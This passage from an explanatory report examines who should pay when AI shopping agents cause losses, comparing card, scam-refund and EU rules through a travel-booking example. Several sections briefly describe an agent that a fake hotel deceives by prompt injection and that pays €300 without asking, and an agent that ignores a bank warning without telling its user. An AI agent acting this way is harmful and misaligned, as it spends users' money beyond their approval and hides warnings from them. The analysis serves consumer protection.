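These laws don't help an adult whose agent booked the wrong flight. A child's case could be different in Utah, where the act as passed in 2025 lets a harmed child or a parent sue the store for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If the store let a 15-year-old subscribe to the travel app without asking a parent, and the agent then spent €900 on the wrong flight, the family could argue that the missing consent led to the loss. The store would reply that the agent's mistake caused the loss.

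### Whether anyone was deceived when the agent paid €300

The agent paid the fake merchant by card. The table compares that payment with a bank transfer, and distinguishes a user who saw the fake hotel and approved it from one whose agent paid without asking. Its entries are based on the assumption that the EU's new regulation is in force.

| Scheme | User saw the fake hotel and approved it | Only the agent saw it |
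|---|---|---|
| Section 75, UK credit card | Card lender pays | Card lender probably pays |
| Regulation Z, US credit card | User can withhold what is still unpaid, if the distance rule allows | The same |
| UK scam repayment, bank transfer | Sending firm pays, then recovers half | Disputed |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Probably no refund, unless the bank's fraud prevention was inadequate | Refund if the fraudster counts as having initiated the payment, then possible recovery from the host |
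| App store accountability acts | Nothing for an adult | Nothing for an adult |

Who was deceived hardly matters under the card rules, because a merchant that takes €300 for a room and supplies none has broken its contract whether a person or a program chose the room. A British user is therefore better off claiming for breach of contract than for misrepresentation. Misrepresentation would require proof that a false statement led the user to buy, and the user never read the statement.

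Under the British scam rules, by contrast, somebody must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring the money for the payment to count as a scam. If the agent shows the user a fake hotel and the user approves it, the fraudster has deceived a consumer through the agent. If the agent pays without asking the user, a payment firm can argue that the fraudster deceived only software, which is not a consumer.

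A user whose agent was deceived has a good argument for their claim, because these rules count small companies and charities as consumers, and a fraudster can deceive those only through someone who acts for them. If a charity's bookkeeper falls for a false invoice, the payment firm does not refuse the charity's claim on the ground that the fraudster deceived the bookkeeper. An AI agent also acts for someone else, though the comparison is imperfect because the bookkeeper is a person.

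English criminal courts had doubted whether anyone could deceive a machine, so the Fraud Act 2006 provides that a person can make a false representation to a system or device, with or without human involvement. The scam repayment rules contain no such provision, so a payment firm could argue that the regulator did not intend them to cover deceived software.

The scam rules apply only to authorised payments, which the regulator defines as those to which the customer gave explicit consent, either individually or as part of a series. A user whose agent was deceived by a prompt injection may not have given that consent, and so might be able to ask for an ordinary refund of an unauthorised payment instead.

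The payment firm could argue that the user authorised the €300 by giving the agent standing permission to make a series of payments. It could also argue that nobody deceived the user, who never saw the page. If both arguments succeeded, the payment would be neither unauthorised nor a scam, and the user would get nothing under either rule.

Those arguments are hard to reconcile, because the firm treats the agent's decision as the user's own in the first, but in the second treats the agent as a third party whose mistakes have nothing to do with the user. A bank would find it especially hard to deny that deceiving the agent deceived the customer if its terms made the agent's orders the customer's own, as Wells Fargo's now do in the United States.

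The firm might still refuse to pay on the grounds that the consumer did not take enough care. British banks often check whether the name on the receiving account matches the name the payer entered, and warn the payer if it does not. An agent could receive that warning and go ahead with the payment without telling the user. Under the rules, consumers should take account of warnings, but the rules do not cover a warning that only software received.

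Two British reviews could settle these points. In *Modernising payment services regulation* (July 2026), the government acknowledged that the current regulations predate AI and asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for payments by agents. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The topics include guidance on the care expected of customers and on civil disputes, but not agents.

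## Whether stores and payment firms should owe duties for agents

The laws on credit cards and bank scams make some intermediaries pay for wrongs they did not commit. People disagree about whether lawmakers should do the same for AI agents. The argument in favour runs roughly as follows:

1. Users cannot judge how reliable an agent is before they depend on it.
2. When an agent causes a loss, its developer may be too small or too far away to pay.
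3. App stores and payment companies can prevent these losses, or spread them over many customers, more cheaply than users can.
4. The same companies profit from selling agents and from the purchases agents make.
5. They should therefore answer for at least some of the losses.

The four factual claims may be true for some companies or kinds of loss but not others. The conclusion also requires a principle for deciding who should bear a loss, which legal scholars have often borrowed from economics.

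### The cheapest cost avoider and the gatekeeper

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out the best-known version in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted the law to minimise the sum of three costs. Primary costs are the harm from accidents plus the effort of avoiding them. Secondary costs arise when one person bears a loss that many could have shared. Tertiary costs are those of running the legal system.

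Calabresi proposed making the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, whether or not that party was at fault. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff defined this as the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

Suppose the travel agent books the wrong day once in every 200 bookings, and each mistake costs €900. The average loss is €4.50 per booking. If a bank phoned every customer to check the date, at €6 per call, the calls would cost more than the mistakes. A screen that shows the date in large type and requires a tap to confirm costs almost nothing, and only the developer can add it to the app. The developer should therefore bear the loss under Calabresi's test.

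But a developer with no money in the EU can ignore a liability it will never have to pay. An app store could still make it add the screen, by refusing to list travel agents that lack one. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this kind of responsibility gatekeeper liability. It falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as an accountant can by refusing to sign false accounts. Kraakman thought it was likely to succeed only under four conditions:

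- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

This theory fits the €300 fraud much better than the €900 flight. Setting up a fake hotel is serious misconduct, and penalties rarely reach the people who do it. Nobody meant to book the flight for a Saturday, and at worst the travel app's developer made a careless product.

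*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) points out that gatekeeper liability only supplements the liability of the wrongdoer and the wrongdoer's company. To justify it even for real misconduct, lawmakers have to show that the combination deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is very hard to establish. Britain's duty to repay scam victims is one of the few cases with figures, and prevention there appears to have saved more than it cost. No comparable figures exist for agents, which have made few purchases so far.

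### What users can judge and developers can pay

Users have little information when they choose an agent. Visa's benchmark showed large differences between models, but users rarely know which model an app runs on, and the developer can change it at any time. Star ratings are much less informative about a mistake that happens once in 200 bookings than about faults that many customers notice.

Users can more easily catch a mistake, such as a ticket for the wrong day, when the agent shows them the purchase before paying. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, the law professor Christoph Busch argues that an agent whose decisions the consumer confirms at every step should not face the same rules as one that acts autonomously. This makes sense, and it means the case for new duties is weaker now than it may soon be. OpenAI's wallet still requires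 users to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, arguing that an agent that needs approval each time is only a faster checkout button.

The travel app's developer cannot pay for the losses, but OpenAI and Google could easily refund wrong flights. This supports requiring stores to pay when the developer cannot or will not, but it is no reason to make them pay first for every loss. The EU's product liability rules already use a similar order of liability for the photos.

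### What app review can catch

Apple's and Google's rules for AI apps mostly concern content and privacy, though both companies inspect apps before listing them and so seem like natural gatekeepers. Since January 2024, Google has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. In November 2025, Apple added a rule requiring apps to disclose when they share personal data with an outside company's AI and to get the user's permission first. Apple's guidelines also make developers responsible for chatbots offered inside their apps but not included in the file Apple reviewed. None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate for bookings.

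A store would find such a rate hard to check. If the agent gets the date wrong once in 200 bookings, a reviewer who makes ten test bookings has about a 5% chance of seeing the mistake. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need about 600 bookings. Apple received about 7.8 million app submissions in 2024, or roughly 150,000 a week, according to its transparency report.

The agent may also change after approval. Apple bars apps from downloading code that changes their features, and Google bars apps from updating themselves outside Google Play. Both rules cover code on the phone, but the travel agent makes its decisions on the developer's servers, where the developer can replace the model or rewrite its instructions without submitting anything to the store. An agent that passed 600 test bookings in March could therefore fail the same tests in April.

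Stores have better ways to prevent harm than testing each app:

- They can require a feature, such as a confirmation screen before any non-refundable purchase. A reviewer can check in minutes whether the screen exists.
- They can watch complaints. A user sees one wrong flight, whereas Apple could see 40 refund requests about wrong dates in a week and suspend the app.
- Apple and Google also make the phone's operating system, which normally shows its own prompt before an app deletes photos from the shared library. They could refuse to let agents bypass that prompt, though it would not protect photos that an agent reaches through a cloud account.

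These measures are cheap, which is a reason to give stores a duty to take particular precautions. It is a much weaker reason to make a store pay whenever an agent errs, since the store could not have found most of the mistakes that remain.

### What payment companies can prevent, and what they earn

The acquirer is the natural gatekeeper against the fake merchant. Chargebacks already give it a reason to check merchants, so Kraakman's condition that private incentives be inadequate is largely unmet, and a new duty would add little.

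Nobody on the payment side has a similar reason to prevent the wrong flight, but the networks could create one. Wagman gives the example of chip cards. Card companies made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain counterfeit losses, which pushed shops to buy new terminals. A network could likewise make an agent provider bear the €900 loss if its agent paid without recording the travel date in the user's instructions. Wagman doubts the industry will do this by itself, because every company writing the standards would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

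Payment companies can also spread losses. Losing €900 would barely affect a bank with a million cardholders, while a user might have to cancel a holiday. But an insurer can spread losses just as well, so this is a reason for some large company to pay, not necessarily the bank.

These companies earn little compared with the losses. EU law caps the card issuer's fee at 0.2% of a debit card purchase and 0.3% of a credit card purchase, so the issuer earns at most €2.70 on the €900 flight. It would need the fees from about 333 such sales to cover one wrong ticket. The store earns €3 a month from a small developer's €20 subscription and nothing from the flight, so one ticket would use up 25 years of its commission from that user.

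Profit alone is also a weak reason for liability. The phone network and the company that rents servers to the developer earn money from agents too, but few people would make them pay for a Saturday ticket. Profit matters more when it comes with control. A store that selects apps, sets conditions and takes a commission can raise that commission to cover the risk and exclude developers who cause too many losses.

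### What new duties could make worse

#### Blocking too much

Payment companies can exclude lawful products from the market without a court ruling. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, removed hundreds of adult games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. A week later itch.io, a store for independent games, hid its adult works from search while it reviewed them. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had urged payment companies to stop serving both stores because of games that depicted rape and incest, but the restrictions also affected many other lawful works.

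Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction. Valve replied that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule against transactions that could damage its brand. The affected game makers faced much the same problem as the travel app's user, because each company could say another was responsible.

Liability for agents could have a similar effect. If a developer has 200 subscribers at €20 a month, the store earns €7,200 a year in commission at the lower rate. Paying for eight wrong flights would cancel that out, so a store liable for them might drop the app. The store would lose almost nothing by being too strict, while users would lose an agent that might have served nearly all of them well. Van Loo (2020) finds in *The New Gatekeepers* that regulators in several industries already make large firms police other companies, and warns that a badly designed duty gives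 those firms authority in some area without holding them accountable for how they use it.

One reply is that Valve's payment processors were worried about damage to their reputations, which has no limit, whereas a wrong flight costs €900 and an insurer can cover it. A store that could accept proof of insurance would have less reason to reject small developers. Developers would still need a right to an explanation and an appeal. The Digital Services Act gives them that right when a large platform removes their app, but not when a card network refuses to register an agent.

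#### Helping the largest stores

Apple and Google could absorb the cost of new duties more easily than a new store could. They also offer their own AI assistants, so a duty to keep unsafe agents out would let them cite safety as a reason to exclude competitors. Lawmakers could exempt small stores, as the Digital Services Act does for some of its marketplace rules, but users of those stores would then not get the protection.

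The government could also take over vetting from the stores. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has published a draft AI AGENT Act that would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). If a store had to accept any agent on a public registry, it could not use safety as a pretext for rejecting one. But the government would then have the same trouble as the stores in testing software that keeps changing.

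#### Raising prices and weakening care

Subscribers would bear much of the cost of compensation. If 1% of the travel app's users lost €900 in a year, covering them would cost €9 per user, or €0.75 a month on a €20 subscription, before administration. At 10%, it would cost €7.50 a month, and the agent would probably not be worth selling. Users already bear these losses, but the subscription price doesn't include them. A price that did would at least let users compare a careless agent with a careful one, though people who check every booking would also pay for the losses of those who never check.

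Developers might take less care if the store always paid for harm done by their agents. The usual answer is to let the store recover the money from the developer, and to make insurers charge more after each claim. That works for a developer who intends to stay in business, but not for one who would close the company and open another. To guard against this, a store could hold back some of the developer's income for a few months as a deposit.

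Users might also be less careful, though there is not yet clear evidence of this from Britain's repayments to scam victims. Dishonest claims are a greater worry with agents than with scams. A traveller who asked an agent for a Saturday flight and then changed plans could say that the agent had misheard, and a company liable for agents' mistakes could not disprove this without a record of the instruction.

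#### Agents from outside any store

People can use ChatGPT on its website, install an agent in a browser or run open-source software on their own computers. If stores raised their prices to cover agents' mistakes, developers and users would have a reason to go elsewhere. This is a serious problem under Kraakman's condition, which requires gatekeepers to prevent misconduct whatever alternatives the market offers.

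A duty on app stores alone would leave out many of the agents that do the most without supervision. A duty on payment firms would reach more agents, since any agent that buys with a card has to use a card network, wherever the user got it. But it would miss stablecoin payments and harms that involve no payment, such as deleted photos. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide which gatekeeper owes a duty based on the type of loss.

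### Five duties applied to the €1,820

Proposed duties for stores and payment firms range from identifying the developer to paying the user directly. The table shows what the user in the travel case would recover under each duty alone if the developer had broken its contract but had no money the user could collect.

| Duty | €20 fee | €900 flight | €300 fake merchant | €600 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
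| Verify and name the developer | No | No | No | No | €0 |
| Require the developer to insure | No | Yes, if the user can prove the instruction | Possibly | Yes | €1,500 to €1,800 |
| Keep records | No | No | No | No | €0 |
| Offer one point of claim | Yes, if the refund rules allow it | No | Yes, through a chargeback | Only if the store is liable | €320, or €920 with the photos |
| Pay first, then recover, for fraud only | No | No | Yes | No | €300 |
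| Pay first, then recover, for agents' errors too | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | €1,820 |

*Verifying and naming the developer* is the cheapest duty, and EU law already imposes most of it on app stores. It lets the user identify and sue the developer. If the developer could pay, the user might recover the whole €1,820, but the company in this case has no money, so the user would learn only its name.

*Insurance* deals directly with the developer's inability to pay. In a close precedent, the EU requires payment companies that start transfers from customers' bank accounts to hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. The value of insurance for agents would depend on the policy's terms. Many liability policies exclude purely financial losses, which would leave out the flight, and many have an excess of more than €900. An agent policy could avoid the problem of the excess by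 following EU motor insurance rules, which let accident victims claim directly from the insurer and bar the insurer from deducting an excess. Wagman thinks a clear allocation of losses would create a market for such cover, because insurers can price a risk once they know who bears it. Insurers would still need data on how often agents fail, and one software error could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

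A store could require developers to keep *records* of the user's instructions for a year and let the user download them. Records alone wouldn't reimburse the user, but the user could hardly get the €900 from an insurer without one. The main drawback is the loss of privacy.

*One point of claim* would let the user send a single complaint to, say, the app store, which would pass each part to the company responsible. This would help with the scattered deadlines and forms that make small claims hardly worth bringing. It would not create any new right, so the €900 would stay lost. CERRE's paper makes a related proposal to build redress into the technical protocols that agents use for shopping. The same message that confirmed an order could then carry a complaint about it.

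*Paying first and recovering later* helps the user most, but how much the user gets back depends almost entirely on which losses it covers. Rules copied from Britain's scam rules would return at most €300. A duty that also covered an agent's mistakes in carrying out instructions would return everything, but someone would have to decide whether the agent made a mistake or the user gave a vague instruction. For example, a user who asked for "a flight around Friday" should not get €900 back for a Saturday ticket.

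Who pays matters as much as which duty is imposed. A store could reasonably refund the subscription it sold, but making it pay for flights would expose it to losses far above its commission. For purchases, the company that registers the agent for payments is better placed to pay, because it can demand a deposit or proof of insurance before the agent spends anything. Insurance combined with records would recover up to €1,800 in the travel case while leaving the final cost with developers as a group. The user would wait longer for an insurance payment than for one from the bank, and unless the store or network had to check that policies were current, a developer could let one lapse and leave the user uninsured.

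### Who supported which duties in 2025 and 2026

#### Banks and consumer groups

Banks asked for common standards while trying to avoid bearing the losses themselves. On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America and other banks published principles for shopping by agents and warned of scams, fraud and data privacy breaches, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). In *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, Pizzolato (2026) adds Capital One to the group and notes that financial technology and payment companies were already going ahead with the technology. In November, Citizens joined the US banks that hold customers responsible for outside agents, according to Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). This source is an agency's blog post, but it matches the better-documented changes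 at other banks.

Consumer groups wanted more legislation, though they rarely said which company should pay. *Position Paper DFA* (2025), published by the Portuguese group DECO in October 2025, called for specific rules on contracts that people make through chatbots and virtual assistants. In August 2025, Busch had argued that the EU's planned consumer law should explicitly regulate agents that make purchases, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025).

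Some proposals concern an agent's loyalty more than its accuracy. Warner's draft would make agents operate like fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must put their clients' interests first. Wagman also wants a duty of loyalty, because a company that earns fees from merchants may steer its users towards them. Such a duty would help someone whose agent chose a worse hotel for a commission, but it would not help with the Saturday flight, since a loyal agent can still mix up two dates.

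#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made claims under national law easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. An AI travel agent would probably not have counted as high-risk. The directive would not have given the travel app's user a new right to the €900 or made an app store pay it, so its withdrawal hurt the user less than the debate might suggest.

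The dispute returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. On 22 October the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in the European Parliament, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist vice-president from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a liability act that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

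Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had taken the same position as Kokalari at a summit in Dublin a week earlier. The division does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a centre-right German, was among the members who saw gaps in the law.

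Both sides were arguing about the companies that build AI. A new liability act of the kind the Socialists and Greens want could give the user a better claim against the developer or the model supplier, but it would not settle what an app store or a bank owes when neither the developer nor the supplier can be made to pay.

#### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. It is mainly about manipulative design, influencer marketing, addictive features and unfair personalisation. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of the digital rights network EDRi writes that it also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf. She welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still relies on people to protect themselves,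 for example by switching off addictive features.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), breaking one of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The fine would not go to the user, but consumers can already claim compensation for harm from unfair practices, so a user might recover money from a developer whose agent broke one of the new rules. An honest mistake about a date, however, would be hard to treat as an unfair practice.

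The European consumer organisation BEUC backed the proposal for its limits on manipulative design and hidden advertising in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), released the day before the proposal was published. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, opposed it. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), CCIA Europe objects that several national and EU authorities would supervise the rules on chatbots and agents, and asks lawmakers to enforce existing laws first. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when agents are involved.

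Busch accepts that lawmakers could regulate too early, while the technology's direction is still uncertain. He considers delay the greater risk, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies already dominated them. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, and by mid-November neither Parliament nor the member states had taken a position on it.
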